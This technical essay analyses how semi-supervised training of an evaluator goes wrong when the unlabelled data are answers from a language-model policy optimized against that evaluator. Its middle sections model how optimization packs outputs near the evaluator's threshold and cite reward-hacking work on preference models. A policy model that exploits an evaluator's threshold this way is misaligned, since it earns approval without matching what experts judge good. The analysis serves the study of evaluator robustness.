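# Cluster and low-density assumptions of semi-supervised learning when the unlabelled data come from an optimizer

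## What semi-supervised learning assumes about unlabelled data

Semi-supervised learning trains a classifier on a small set of labelled examples and a much larger set of unlabelled ones. People use it when examples are easy to collect but hard to label, hoping that the unlabelled examples will produce a better classifier than the labelled ones alone. The unlabelled examples sometimes help, but they can also make the classifier worse. Mey and Loog (2020) survey the theory in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization* and trace much of the difference to assumptions about how the distribution of the examples relates to their labels.

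Suppose a company has a language model, called the policy, that answers technical questions. To train the policy to give better answers, the company needs a score for every answer, which is far more scores than human experts can supply. So it builds an evaluator, a learned classifier that accepts or rejects the policy's answers. Experts have judged 500 answers, and these expert labels are the only trusted evidence of what a good answer is. The company has also stored a million answers that no expert has read, called the logs. It wants to train the evaluator on both the expert labels and the logs.

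The evaluator receives each answer as a list of numbers x and computes a raw score z, the logit. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the logit into a probability of acceptance, q. A logit of 0 gives q = 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of 4 gives 0.98. The answers with z = 0 form the evaluator's decision boundary. How undecided the evaluator is about an answer has a standard measure, the prediction entropy

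H = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q).

With natural logarithms, H peaks at 0.69 on the evaluator's boundary and falls to 0.37 at z = ±2 and 0.09 at z = ±4. An evaluator with low entropy is confident but may still be wrong. Correctness is defined by a separate quantity, η(x), the probability that an expert would accept answer x. The true boundary is where η(x) = 1/2, and the goal is to move the evaluator's boundary there.

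### Smoothness, clusters and low density

Semi-supervised learning relies mainly on three assumptions, each of which links η(x) to p(x), the density of the unlabelled data. Under the smoothness assumption, two inputs that lie close together probably share a label. As Mey and Loog point out, this depends on what "close" means, and unlabelled data offer a better definition than plain distance. Under the cluster assumption, which supplies such a definition, points in the same dense group share a label. Under low-density separation, the true boundary between the classes runs through regions with little data.

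Suppose that a single number describes each answer, and that the logs form two bell-shaped clusters of equal size, centred at −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 1. Experts accept nearly everything in the right-hand cluster and reject nearly everything in the left-hand one. The density at the centre of each cluster is about 45 times the density at the midpoint between them. Only 0.6 per cent of answers fall within half a unit of the midpoint, which is about three of the 500 labelled answers and about 6,000 of the logged ones. Three labels locate the boundary only roughly, but the logs are enough to find the point of lowest density between the clusters, which is where low-density separation puts the boundary.

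If the data lay on a line, 500 labels would be enough to place the boundary quite well without unlabelled data. But the representations that language models use have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and in 500 dimensions a flat boundary can reproduce any labelling of 500 points in general position. Many different boundaries therefore fit the labels, and the low-density region between clusters is much more useful for choosing among them.

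The cluster assumption and low-density separation are nearly the same claim, differing only in emphasis. If the true boundary passed through the middle of a dense group, the group would contain points with different labels, and the cluster assumption would fail. If the boundary stays out of every dense region, no path inside a dense group crosses it, so the whole group shares a label. Neither assumption requires a boundary in every low-density region. Two separate groups may both consist of good answers written in different styles, and only expert labels can show this.

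Finding the valley requires no labels. In *Learning Low-Density Separators*, Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2008) proved that simple procedures converge on the flat boundary of lowest density as the unlabelled sample grows, provided that a unique one exists. In one dimension, taking the midpoint of the widest gap between neighbouring points is enough. They also proved that no procedure can guarantee a fixed rate of convergence for all distributions. A learner can therefore locate this boundary from the logs alone, though perhaps slowly. However, no number of logs can establish that the expert's judgement changes there.

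### Why unlabelled data need an assumption

The reason is a short piece of Bayesian algebra. Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, report a remark of Seeger's: if the priors on P(x) and P(y|x) factorize, then unlabelled data are useless for telling the classes apart. Let a parameter μ govern which answers occur, and let a parameter θ govern how experts label an answer once they have it. Suppose that one's prior beliefs about μ and θ are independent. After n labelled answers and m logs, the joint posterior is proportional to

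[ p(θ) · ∏ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) ] × [ p(μ) · ∏ p(xᵢ | μ) · ∏ p(xⱼ | μ) ],

where i runs over the labelled answers and j over the logs. The logs appear only in the right-hand bracket, and θ appears only in the left-hand one. Integrate μ out and the right-hand bracket becomes a constant. A million logs, or infinitely many, leave the belief about θ exactly where the 500 labels put it.

Grandvalet and Bengio assume that labels are missing at random, which means that, for a given x, the chance that an answer is labelled does not depend on what its label would be. A company that sends answers to its experts whenever a customer complains may well break this assumption, and a missing label then becomes weak evidence about quality.

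To get anything from the logs, the modeller has to link μ with θ, and the cluster assumption is one such link. A link can be so strong that p(x) alone determines the best classifier. Mey and Loog describe a construction of this kind by Göpfert and colleagues, in which a semi-supervised learner can make no error while a supervised one still has to learn at the usual rate. A wrong link does harm. In one experiment, Grandvalet and Bengio drew data from two bell-shaped clusters in 50 dimensions but let the class depend on which of two coordinates was larger, so the true boundary cut each cluster through its middle. A mixture model, which fits one cluster to each class, got steadily worse as they added unlabelled data. Their own method, which rewards confident predictions on unlabelled examples, was unharmed only because cross-validation on the labelled examples had set the weight of the unlabelled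 ones close to zero.

Even if Seeger's argument holds, the company could use its logs to decide where the evaluator most needs to be accurate, though the logs would not show what an expert would accept. A classifier's error rate is an average over p(x), so mistakes on common inputs raise it most. Mey and Loog discuss methods that use p(x) in this way to lower the error rate when P(x) and P(y|x) are independent.

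### What the cluster assumption buys when it holds

Rigollet, in *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption*, defined the assumption precisely and proved that unlabelled data can help when it holds. For a density level λ > 0, the region Γ(λ) where p(x) ≥ λ splits into connected pieces T₁, T₂ and so on. The cluster assumption at level λ holds if the sign of η(x) − 1/2 is constant on each piece. Experts may disagree about particular answers within a piece, as long as the majority verdict is the same for every answer in it. A lower λ makes the pieces larger and the assumption stricter.

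The procedure is about as simple as it could be. Estimate the dense region from the logs, merge pieces that nearly touch, and let the expert labels inside each piece take a majority vote. Rigollet measures its excess error, meaning the error beyond that of the best possible classifier, and counts it only inside Γ(λ). With n labels and m logs it is at most

Õ( m^(−α) / (1 − t) ) + e^(−n(tδ)²/2)

for any t between 0 and 1. (His proof carries a factor of 2 before the exponential, which the statement of the theorem omits.) Here α is the rate at which the estimate of the dense region improves, and Õ hides constants and logarithms. The number δ is a floor on how much each piece matters: take |2η(x) − 1|, which is 1 where experts always agree and 0 where they split evenly, and add it up over the answers in the piece, weighted by density. Every piece must come to at least δ or to exactly zero.

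When m is very large, the first term nearly vanishes and the error falls exponentially in the number of labels, n. In supervised learning it typically falls at a rate between 1/√n and 1/n. In the toy model with two equal heaps, suppose nine in ten experts agree with the majority in each heap. Then δ = 0.4, and the version of the bound for a known density, 2e^(−nδ²/2), gives 0.0007 at 100 labels and less than 10^(−16) at 500.

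The rate holds only under certain conditions. The clusters must lie a fixed distance apart and have no vanishingly thin parts. The estimate of the dense region must converge, and must err mostly by leaving dense points out. Labelled and unlabelled answers must come from the same distribution. Outside the dense region, only labels help, not the logs. The bound also weakens quickly as the number of clusters grows. If the same logs split into 20 equal clusters, δ drops to 0.04 and the bound at 500 labels exceeds 1, so it gives no information. This is partly because the bound is loose, since a majority vote of 25 labels in a cluster with nine-to-one agreement would almost never give the wrong label. But a cluster with no expert label is a real problem, because Rigollet's rule assigns it the label 0, here "reject", by default.

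### Cause, effect and the expert's verdict

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, proposed that when to expect the assumption to hold depends on whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features. When someone intends to write a 7 and produces an image of a 7, the label causes the image. The density of images is therefore a mixture of the densities that each digit produces, and its peaks reflect the classes. Predicting the digit from the image is anticausal learning, because it infers the cause from the effect.

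Causal learning instead predicts an effect from its cause. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of predicting splicing patterns, the ways in which cells cut and rejoin genetic transcripts, from genomic sequences. The basic splicing mechanism may well be the same across species, in which case the statistics of the sequences carry no information about how the mechanism splices them. P(x) should then be independent of P(y|x), and they call semi-supervised learning "pointless" here. This is the same factorization as Seeger's, and the causal mechanism gives a physical reason to assume it.

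Their paper re-analyses other people's benchmarks and proves no theorems. They sorted the datasets into causal and anticausal by their own judgement. In one collection of regression problems, unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156) and made little difference on most of the nine causal ones (p = 0.65). In *Semi-Supervised Interpolation in an Anticausal Learning Scenario*, Janzing and Schölkopf (2015) later proved that unlabelled data help if and only if the independence condition fails, but only for the narrow problem of interpolating an increasing function. Many real problems mix the two directions, as when a doctor predicts a disease from both risk factors and symptoms. For these problems, von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019) argue in *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption* that the useful information lies in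 how the effects are distributed given the causes, and they look for clusters in that distribution.

Predicting an expert's judgement of an answer appears to be a causal task. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) classifies language tasks by whether the text or the label came first. Predicting a reviewer's sentiment is anticausal because the sentiment precedes the review and shapes it. Predicting an annotation that somebody else adds to a finished text is causal because the annotation comes after the text. The company's experts read finished answers, so a change to the answer may change the verdict, but not the reverse. Across published results, Jin and colleagues found a mean gain from unlabelled data of 0.04 points on 55 causal tasks and 1.70 points on 50 anticausal ones (p = 0.011). This is a fairly noisy tendency. The causal results had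 a standard deviation of 4.23 points, so individual studies could show large gains or large losses, and Jin and colleagues warn of selection bias in what researchers publish.

Natural data often cluster by class, regardless of the order in which the labels were collected. Von Kügelgen and colleagues observe that the best-known successes, such as handwritten digits and document topics, are mostly anticausal, and answers to questions may have a similar structure. A writer who knows the subject answers differently from one who is guessing, and the writer's knowledge affects both the wording and the expert's verdict. Schölkopf and colleagues group such cases, where a hidden common cause connects features and label, with the anticausal ones, because p(x) may be informative there too. The cluster assumption is therefore at least reasonable for answers written by people, or by a policy trained only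 on people's writing.

Whether the cluster assumption is reasonable depends on where the clusters came from. In a footnote, Jin and colleagues note that the independence of questions and answers becomes doubtful when the person asking knows the respondent and adjusts the questions to suit, as in a classroom. Something similar happens when the company trains its policy against the evaluator. Training shifts probability towards answers with high logits, so p(x) comes to depend on the evaluator, not on the expert.

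Seeger's algebra extends to this case. Suppose that the evaluator learned about the experts only through their 500 labels, that the policy learned about them only through the evaluator, and that the reference policy, which is the policy before this training, carried no information about their standards. Then any information in the logs about the experts came through those 500 labels, so given the labels, the posterior for θ is the same with or without the logs, however sharp the clusters. In practice the reference policy does carry some information about the experts' standards, because it learned from human writing. Some of that information may survive the training, and how much is an empirical question. A semi-supervised learner will treat a low-density region in the logs as the place where the experts' labels change. If the policy's training created that region, it may mark only the evaluator's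 boundary and not the experts'.

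## How optimization changes where the outputs lie

Whether and where training creates a low-density region in the logs depends on what the training rewards. For the most common objective, the density of the logs can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

A company that trains its policy against an evaluator usually adds a penalty for straying from the reference policy. The training then maximizes

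E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where y is an answer, r(y) is its reward, π is the policy in training and π₀ is the reference policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two policies agree, and the weight β sets the price of letting them differ. The best possible policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This operation is called exponential tilting. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it with a Lagrange multiplier. Setting the derivative of the objective with respect to π(y) to zero gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + a constant, and exponentiating gives the formula. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, reaches the same result without calculus. The objective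 equals β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*), and since a KL divergence is never negative and vanishes only when the two distributions coincide, π* is the unique maximum.

If two answers have the same reward, the tilt multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their relative odds stay the same as under the reference policy. An ideal optimizer therefore creates no new clusters among answers that the evaluator scores alike. When the reward depends only on the logit, training changes the density only along the logit, so one number per answer is enough to track the change. The percentages from here until the measurements of real models come from a toy model of this kind.

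### When the reward is the logit

Suppose that the logits of the reference policy's answers follow a normal distribution with mean −3 and variance 1, so the evaluator accepts about one answer in 740. If the reward is the logit itself, the optimized density is proportional to

exp(−(z + 3)²/2) · exp(z/β).

Completing the square shows that this is a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean −3 + 1/β. The distribution of answers shifts to the right without changing shape.

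Before training, 2.3 per cent of the answers lie within one logit of the evaluator's boundary. At β = 1 the share is 16 per cent. At β = 1/3 the answers are centred on the boundary and the share reaches 68 per cent. At β = 0.2 the mean logit is +2, the evaluator accepts 98 per cent of answers, and the share has fallen back to 16 per cent. With this reward, the policy passes through a phase of packing, in which outputs concentrate near the boundary. A company's logs may contain mostly borderline cases if it stops training early and hardly any if it trains longer against the same evaluator.

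Prompts pass through the phase at different values of β. If the reference logits for a prompt have variance s², the tilt moves their mean by s²/β. At β = 0.2, a mean of −3 moves to 2, well past the boundary, if the variance is 1, but only to 0, exactly on the boundary, if the variance is 0.6. Logs pooled over many prompts can therefore still contain answers packed near the boundary long after the typical prompt's answers have moved past it.

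The distribution of logits keeps its shape under optimization only because the reference logits are normal. Dymetman's condition for a best policy to exist is that the reference average of exp(r/β) is finite. If the upper tail of the logits fell off only like e^(−z), this average would be infinite for every β up to 1, and the policy could always gain more reward than it lost to the penalty by moving to higher logits. A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible answers, so it meets the condition, but a heavy tail can still carry the optimized logits much further than the normal model predicts. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh and Nitsure, 2024) shows that the gain in reward grows at most with the square root of the KL divergence when the reference rewards have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. With heavier,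 exponential tails, the bound becomes linear in the divergence. In the toy model, the gain is 1/β and the divergence is 1/(2β²), so the gain is exactly proportional to the square root of the divergence.

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a paper on image generators, shows that if one output has a strictly higher reward than all others, all the probability concentrates on that output as β goes to zero. The logs of a policy trained very hard would then consist of one answer per prompt, probably far from the boundary.

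The company can in principle predict the shift before it trains anything. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a closed formula for the gain in reward that uses only samples from the reference policy and their scores, and assumes no particular reward distribution. The same reweighting of samples, with weights exp(z/β), would estimate how many optimized answers lie near the boundary. The estimate is poor when the optimized answers are rare under the reference policy. At β = 0.2, half of the optimized answers have logits above 2, but a million reference answers would contain on average only 0.3 such answers.

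Companies may also reward the probability of acceptance, σ(z), instead of the logit. This reward rises fastest at the boundary and then levels off. An answer that is certain to be accepted receives a reward of R. When R/β = 20, the optimized density peaks at a logit of about 1, and 53 per cent of answers fall within one logit of the boundary. Raising R/β to 100 moves the peak to 2.7, and raising it to 1,000 moves it to 4.8. The packing near the boundary still ends as R/β grows, but the answers move away very slowly.

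Some companies leave the policy unchanged and select from its outputs. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n answers and the evaluator keeps the one with the highest logit. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves that as a size parameter m grows, and n grows exponentially with it, the KL divergence between the selected and tilted distributions, divided by m, goes to zero. The density argument therefore also applies to selection, though only roughly for any given n. In the toy model, selecting the best of 100 gives a KL divergence from the original policy of at most log 100 = 4.6, nearly the same as the 4.5 from tilting at β = 1/3. Yet selection puts 90 per cent of the answers within one logit of the boundary, compared with 68 per cent for tilting, because the maximum of 100 draws varies less than a single draw.

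### When the reward is pass or fail

Many evaluators return only a verdict. Suppose that an answer earns R if its logit is at least 0 and nothing otherwise. The tilt then multiplies the probability of every passing answer by exp(R/β), leaves the failing ones alone, and rescales. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the resulting share of accepted answers as

A₁ · exp(R/β) / (A₀ + A₁ · exp(R/β)),

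where A₁ is the share that the evaluator accepted before training and A₀ = 1 − A₁. In the toy model A₁ is 0.00135. Half of the answers pass at R/β = 6.6, and 97 per cent pass at R/β = 10.

All passing answers earn the same reward, so optimization does not push them further from the boundary. As R/β grows, the ideal policy approaches the reference policy conditioned on passing, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. He proves that this model has the smallest KL divergence from the reference of any policy whose answers always pass. High logits were rare before training and remain rare among the accepted answers. In the toy model, about 98 per cent of accepted answers lie within one logit of the threshold, and their average logit is 0.28. Further training leaves them packed near the threshold.

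Getting answers just past the boundary takes little KL divergence. At R/β = 10, the policy gets 97 per cent of its answers accepted at a divergence of 6.2. A policy rewarded with the logit itself needs a divergence of 12.5 to get 98 per cent accepted, because it also moves answers well clear of the boundary.

The density jumps at the threshold by a factor of exp(R/β), or about 22,000 at R/β = 10. Out of a million logged answers, about 945,000 would lie within one logit above the threshold and about 700 within one logit below it. Some 32,000 rejected answers would remain around the old peak near −3. The logs are sparsest just below the threshold because the reference density falls all the way from −3 to that point.

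The logs now have the two groups, separated by a region of very low density, that a semi-supervised learner relies on, but that region lies at the evaluator's threshold, whether or not the threshold is in the right place. If the company later moves the threshold, the logs it has already stored will still have a sharp drop in density at the old position.

### When moving an answer has a price

The KL penalty takes no account of distance along the logit. With a pass-or-fail reward, an answer just short of the threshold and one far below it lose probability by the same factor. Strategic classification, a field that studies how people adapt to a classifier that judges them, puts a price on distance instead. Its standard model, as Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, describe it, assumes that people know the classifier perfectly.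 A person with features x gains γ from being accepted and pays c(x, x′) to change the features to x′. The person chooses the x′ that maximizes

γ · f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where f is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. An AI agent that revises a draft until the evaluator accepts it, with every revision costing computing time, would fit the model fairly well.

Moving part of the way to the boundary incurs a penalty and brings no reward, and moving past it increases the penalty without increasing the reward. Each case below the boundary therefore moves exactly onto it if the reward covers the penalty, and otherwise stays where it is. For the toy logits, with a penalty of 1 per logit and γ = 2, the 16 per cent of cases between −2 and 0 all move to z = 0, leaving an empty strip two logits wide. The 84 per cent below −2 do not move.

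Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that such behaviour must either leave the distribution unchanged or make it discontinuous, and they argue that real data mostly fit neither case. FICO credit scores run from 300 to 850, and lenders commonly used 620 as the cutoff for prime-rate loans, but a 2003 dataset of scores shows no jump there. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, and restaurants have a motive to post fake reviews, but the ratings do not bunch significantly at the rounding points. In a field experiment in Kenya, Björkegren and colleagues paid participants if an app classified them as high earners. Even participants who could see the coefficients of the decision rule varied widely in their responses, and those who could not often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction.

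Jagadeesan and colleagues also report a case where the sharp jump did appear. Until 2012, scores on New York's high school exit exams had discontinuities at the pass marks because the teachers who graded the exams knew the cutoff, could set scores directly, and lifted some students just over the line. After reforms removed most of that control, the jumps disappeared, although students had as much reason to pass as before.

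Two common changes to the model leave the strip empty. If some people find it harder than others to change their features, each person still either moves to the boundary or stays put. If people only approximately maximize their gain, they may overshoot, which dissolves the spike, but nobody stops short. In the noisy response model that Jagadeesan and colleagues propose instead, each person responds optimally to a slightly wrong version of the classifier. Someone who underestimates the threshold stops too early and fails. The spike then becomes a smooth hump, the strip fills in, and the distribution can have two peaks. As the noise shrinks, the spike and the empty strip return. The choice of model also affects retraining. When some people respond perfectly and others never adapt, no classifier is performatively stable, meaning optimal for the data it induces.

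*Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2024) weakens the assumption about knowledge differently. Its agents cannot optimize against a complicated prediction function even when they can see all of it, so they choose the best of a finite set of options. A college applicant, for example, can choose which test score to work on but cannot change most of the application. Outputs would then gather at the available options, wherever these lie relative to the boundary.

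A language model under training is probably closer to the New York teachers than to the restaurant owners, because the evaluator scores a very large number of its answers and every score feeds back into the training. Its control is still imperfect, since it samples answers one token at a time and cannot place a logit at exactly 0.01. Its outputs will therefore probably form a hump with soft edges near the threshold and a thinned-out region below it.

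### When the evaluator compares pairs

Evaluators for open-ended tasks often learn from comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) sets out the usual Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that answer y⁺ beats answer y⁻ is

σ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) ).

The difference between the two scores is now the logit, so the decision boundary is where the scores are equal. A pair's distance from the boundary no longer depends on how high the scores are, so two excellent answers with equal scores lie on it, as do two terrible answers with equal scores.

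If the scores of a policy's answers to one prompt are independent and normal with standard deviation s, the difference between two of them is normal with standard deviation s√2. The share of pairs within one logit of the boundary is then 52 per cent with s = 1, 84 per cent with s = 0.5, and more than 99.9 per cent with s = 0.2. Pairs concentrate near the boundary whenever a policy's answers to the same prompt become similar in score, regardless of how good the answers are.

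Exponential tilting does not always have this effect. Rewarding the logit shifts a normal distribution without narrowing it, so the share of near-ties (pairs that differ by less than one logit) stays at 52 per cent at every β. A pass-or-fail reward narrows the distribution a great deal. In the toy model, the accepted answers have a standard deviation of 0.27, and about 98 per cent of the pairs among them are near-ties.

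*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured such a convergence in a training loop where a language model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them itself, and then trains on the best as the chosen example and the worst as the rejected one. The loop trains with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Over four rounds with Llama3.1-8B, the score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank by a factor of nine, and the model's internal representations of the two grew steadily more similar. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the scores for this measurement, so a change in the judge cannot explain the shrinking gap. However, the experiment differs from reinforcement learning against a fixed evaluator because the judge during training was the policy itself, which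 changed in every round.

Evaluators are also least reliable on near-ties. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) compared training sets of 5,000 preference pairs with different score gaps within each pair. On one measure of constraint-following, training on pairs with a gap of at least 3 gave 83.2 per cent, a gap of 2 gave 82.9, and a gap of 1 gave 80.9. The paper attributes the loss to mistakes by the language models that did the scoring, since a small mistake can reverse the order of a close pair. The difference is modest, but the other measures were also lowest at the smallest gap.

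### How much real policies narrow

A real language model may be unable to reach the tilted policy. In his note on binary rewards, Dymetman argues that this limitation pushes policies towards narrower outputs. Reproducing the filtered model requires the right relative probabilities for all passing answers, which a model that generates text token by token may be unable to represent. Memorizing one passing answer is much easier. When β is small, a slight advantage in the pass rate outweighs any difference in KL divergence, so training favours the memorized answer.

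Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens from a three-token vocabulary, where 9 of the 27 possible sequences pass the test. The policy could look back only one token, while the test compared the first token with the last. At 1/β = 5 the trained policy put 97 per cent of its probability on three sequences, and at 1/β = 10 it put 97 per cent on one. Another policy with the same restriction would have stayed much closer to the filtered model, but with a far lower pass rate. Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction, and the example is tiny. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward itself drives the collapse and that the KL penalty only counteracts it, so the result depends on careful tuning.

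The most detailed measurements come from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They examined 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, a family of open language models with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. For each prompt they drew 16 answers and measured the average distance between the answers' sentence embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. The distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the reasoning version, Think, and 0.11 in the general version, Instruct. The effective number of different answers among the 16 fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, and to 1.3 on a set of school mathematics problems.

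Reinforcement learning caused little of this loss of diversity. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, removed 62 per cent of the base model's diversity in Think and 38 per cent in Instruct. DPO removed another 4 points in Think and 23 in Instruct. The final reinforcement-learning stage added 4 points in Think and removed 5 in Instruct. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93 per cent of their diversity on average. Some tasks were exceptions. On the school mathematics problems, Instruct's reinforcement-learning stage alone removed 37 per cent of the base diversity.

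These results are evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning always narrows a policy's outputs. They are weaker evidence about a policy trained against a learned evaluator. The reinforcement-learning stage of Think and Instruct used rewards that a program can verify and had no KL penalty, so the tilting formula does not describe it. DPO is closer to training against a learned evaluator because it was derived from the tilted policy, and it cut diversity substantially in Instruct.

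Some of the lost diversity was in wrong answers, which training is supposed to remove. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct outputs, 83 per cent of the loss remained on an instruction-following benchmark, but only 38 per cent remained on a programming benchmark. The variety of wording often held steady or increased while the variety of meaning fell. In story writing, the lexical measure rose from 0.23 to 0.80 as the embedding distance dropped from 0.54 to 0.20. The answers would therefore be much more densely grouped in an evaluator's representations of meaning than a reader might guess from their wording.

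*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found a similar loss of variety in stories that begin "Once upon a time". In every model family tested, instruction-tuned models produced a much narrower range of stories than their base models, and larger instruction-tuned models generally produced a narrower range than smaller ones. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it cannot separate the effects of individual stages.

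Both diversity studies measured distances between texts or their meanings, and neither recorded an evaluator's logits. They support the premise that a policy's answers to one prompt become more alike, which is most of what packing requires in the pairwise setting. They do not show how many answers lie near an accept-or-reject boundary, so the densities near that boundary in the table below are still predictions.

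| What the training or the agent maximizes | Where the logits lie in the toy model | Share within one logit of the boundary | With more optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reference policy) | One heap around −3 | 2.3% | – |
| The logit, with a KL penalty | The same heap, moved by 1/β | 68% at β = 1/3; 16% at β = 0.2 | Packing passes |
| The acceptance probability, with a KL penalty | A heap that crosses the boundary and then slows down | 53% at R/β = 20 | Packing passes slowly |
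| The highest logit among n answers | A narrower heap that moves right as n grows | 90% at n = 100 | Packing passes slowly |
| Pass or fail, with a KL penalty | A heap just above the threshold, a nearly empty strip below it and a remnant around −3 | 95% at R/β = 10 | Packing persists |
| Acceptance minus a cost of moving, with perfect knowledge | A spike on the boundary, an empty strip below it and an unmoved remainder | 16% at γ = 2 | More cases join the spike as γ grows |
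| The same, with noisy knowledge | A smooth hump around the boundary and no empty strip | Depends on the noise | Approaches the spike as the noise shrinks |
| Victory in pairwise comparison | Score differences centred on zero | 52% at a spread of 1; over 99.9% at 0.2 | Packing grows if the answers become alike |

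## Entropy minimization and pseudo-labels when outputs sit near the boundary

Suppose the company now trains its evaluator on the 500 expert labels and a million logs from the optimized policy. Two standard methods are entropy minimization, which rewards confident predictions on the logs, and pseudo-labelling, which turns the evaluator's own confident predictions into training labels. Both depend on how far each log lies from the evaluator's boundary, so they behave differently when the logs are packed near it.

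### The entropy criterion

By Seeger's argument, the logs can inform the evaluator only through an assumption that links them to the verdicts. Grandvalet and Bengio supply this link as a prior, which favours evaluators whose predictions on unlabelled answers are nearly certain. The prior is proportional to exp(−λH), where H is the entropy of the verdict given the answer, and they estimate H from the unlabelled examples themselves. Adding the logarithm of this prior to the log-likelihood of the expert labels gives the quantity that training maximizes:

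Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ) − λ · Σ H(xⱼ),

where i runs over the labelled answers, j runs over the logs and H(xⱼ) is the prediction entropy of log j.

Both terms are sums, so the effect of a given λ depends on the number of logs. At λ = 1, a million logs carry 2,000 times the weight of 500 labels. Grandvalet and Bengio chose λ by ten-fold cross-validation. On simulated data with two bell-shaped classes in 50 dimensions, where the clusters matched the classes, the entropy term lowered the average error of logistic regression from 14.9 to 14.1 per cent. Knowing every label would have lowered it to 10.4 per cent. The gain was largest when the classes overlapped little.

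To see why the criterion favours sparse regions, take an evaluator with one feature x and the logit z = w(x − b), where b is the threshold and w is the slope. When w is large, only answers very close to b have much entropy, and the average entropy over the logs is approximately

(π²/3) · p(b) / w,

where π²/3, about 3.3, is the area under the entropy curve H(z). Training can therefore reduce the entropy by moving b to a point where the density p(b) is lower. It can also reduce the entropy by increasing w, which leaves the boundary where it is and only makes the predictions more confident.

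*Minimum Density Hyperplanes* (Pavlidis, Hofmeyr and Tasoulis, 2015) points out that the density on a flat boundary becomes arbitrarily low as the boundary moves into the tail, where all the data end up on one side. Its method rules out such solutions with an explicit constraint. The entropy criterion has no such constraint, so only the expert labels stop the evaluator from accepting everything or rejecting everything. A very flexible evaluator can also lower entropy by changing its verdict abruptly in the gaps between neighbouring logs, even in dense regions. Grandvalet and Bengio added a smoothness penalty to prevent this.

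### How experts come to label some answers and not others

The criterion assumes that labels are missing at random, meaning P(h | x, y) = P(h | x), where h records whether the label is missing. *Entropy Regularization*, a later book chapter by the same two researchers, gives opinion polls as a case where this assumption fails, because people who refuse to answer may be hiding an opinion they are ashamed of.

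Labels can still be missing at random when a company chooses which answers to label. *Are labels informative in semi-supervised learning?* (Sportisse, Schmutz and colleagues, 2023) contrasts doctors who skip poor-quality scans with doctors who label sick patients first. Skipping poor scans selects on the features, so the labels are still missing at random, but labelling sick patients first selects on the label itself. A company that sends its experts the longest answers, or those with logits near zero, also selects on the features. One that relies on customer complaints, as in the earlier example, probably selects on the label.

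Bayes' rule gives the size of the resulting bias. Suppose that experts would accept a certain kind of answer slightly more often than not, with a logit of 0.5, and that complaints make the bad answers of this kind three times as likely to reach an expert as the good ones. The odds of acceptance among the labelled answers are then a third of the true odds, and an evaluator that fits the labels perfectly gives these answers a logit of 0.5 − log 3 = −0.6. The entropy term then pushes the evaluator to reject these answers more confidently, even though experts would accept most of them.

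Sportisse and colleagues correct for such selection by weighting each labelled example by the inverse of the chance that an example of its class gets labelled. If experts see a third of the bad answers, each bad answer they label counts three times. The company would have to estimate these chances, and Sportisse and colleagues note that it is difficult even to test whether labels are missing at random. The weighting also cannot help with a kind of answer that experts never see, because there are no labelled examples of it to weight.

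The entropy prior can be wrong even when labels are missing at random. *Entropy Regularization* states the prior for the unlabelled answers specifically, so it holds only if the verdict is nearly certain for those answers. If experts label the easy answers and skip the ones they cannot decide, the unlabelled answers are exactly those with uncertain verdicts. Ahfock and McLachlan (2019), in *On missing label patterns in semi-supervised learning*, examined several biomedical datasets and found evidence that the experts had tended to leave the difficult cases unlabelled.

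Such gaps can be useful to a statistician who models them. If experts skip mostly the cases near the true boundary, the skipped cases show where that boundary is. Ahfock and McLachlan show that ignoring the pattern of missing labels still gives valid estimates when the labels are missing at random, but wastes this information. *Favourable Missingness in Semi-Supervised Classification for Exponential Mixture Models* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies cases where a classifier that models the pattern beats one that has every label but ignores the pattern. *Learning from Uncertainty-dependent Missing Labels for Semi-supervised Classification* (Wang, Wu and McLachlan, 2026) adds that a classifier that models the pattern can never beat one that has both the pattern and all the labels.

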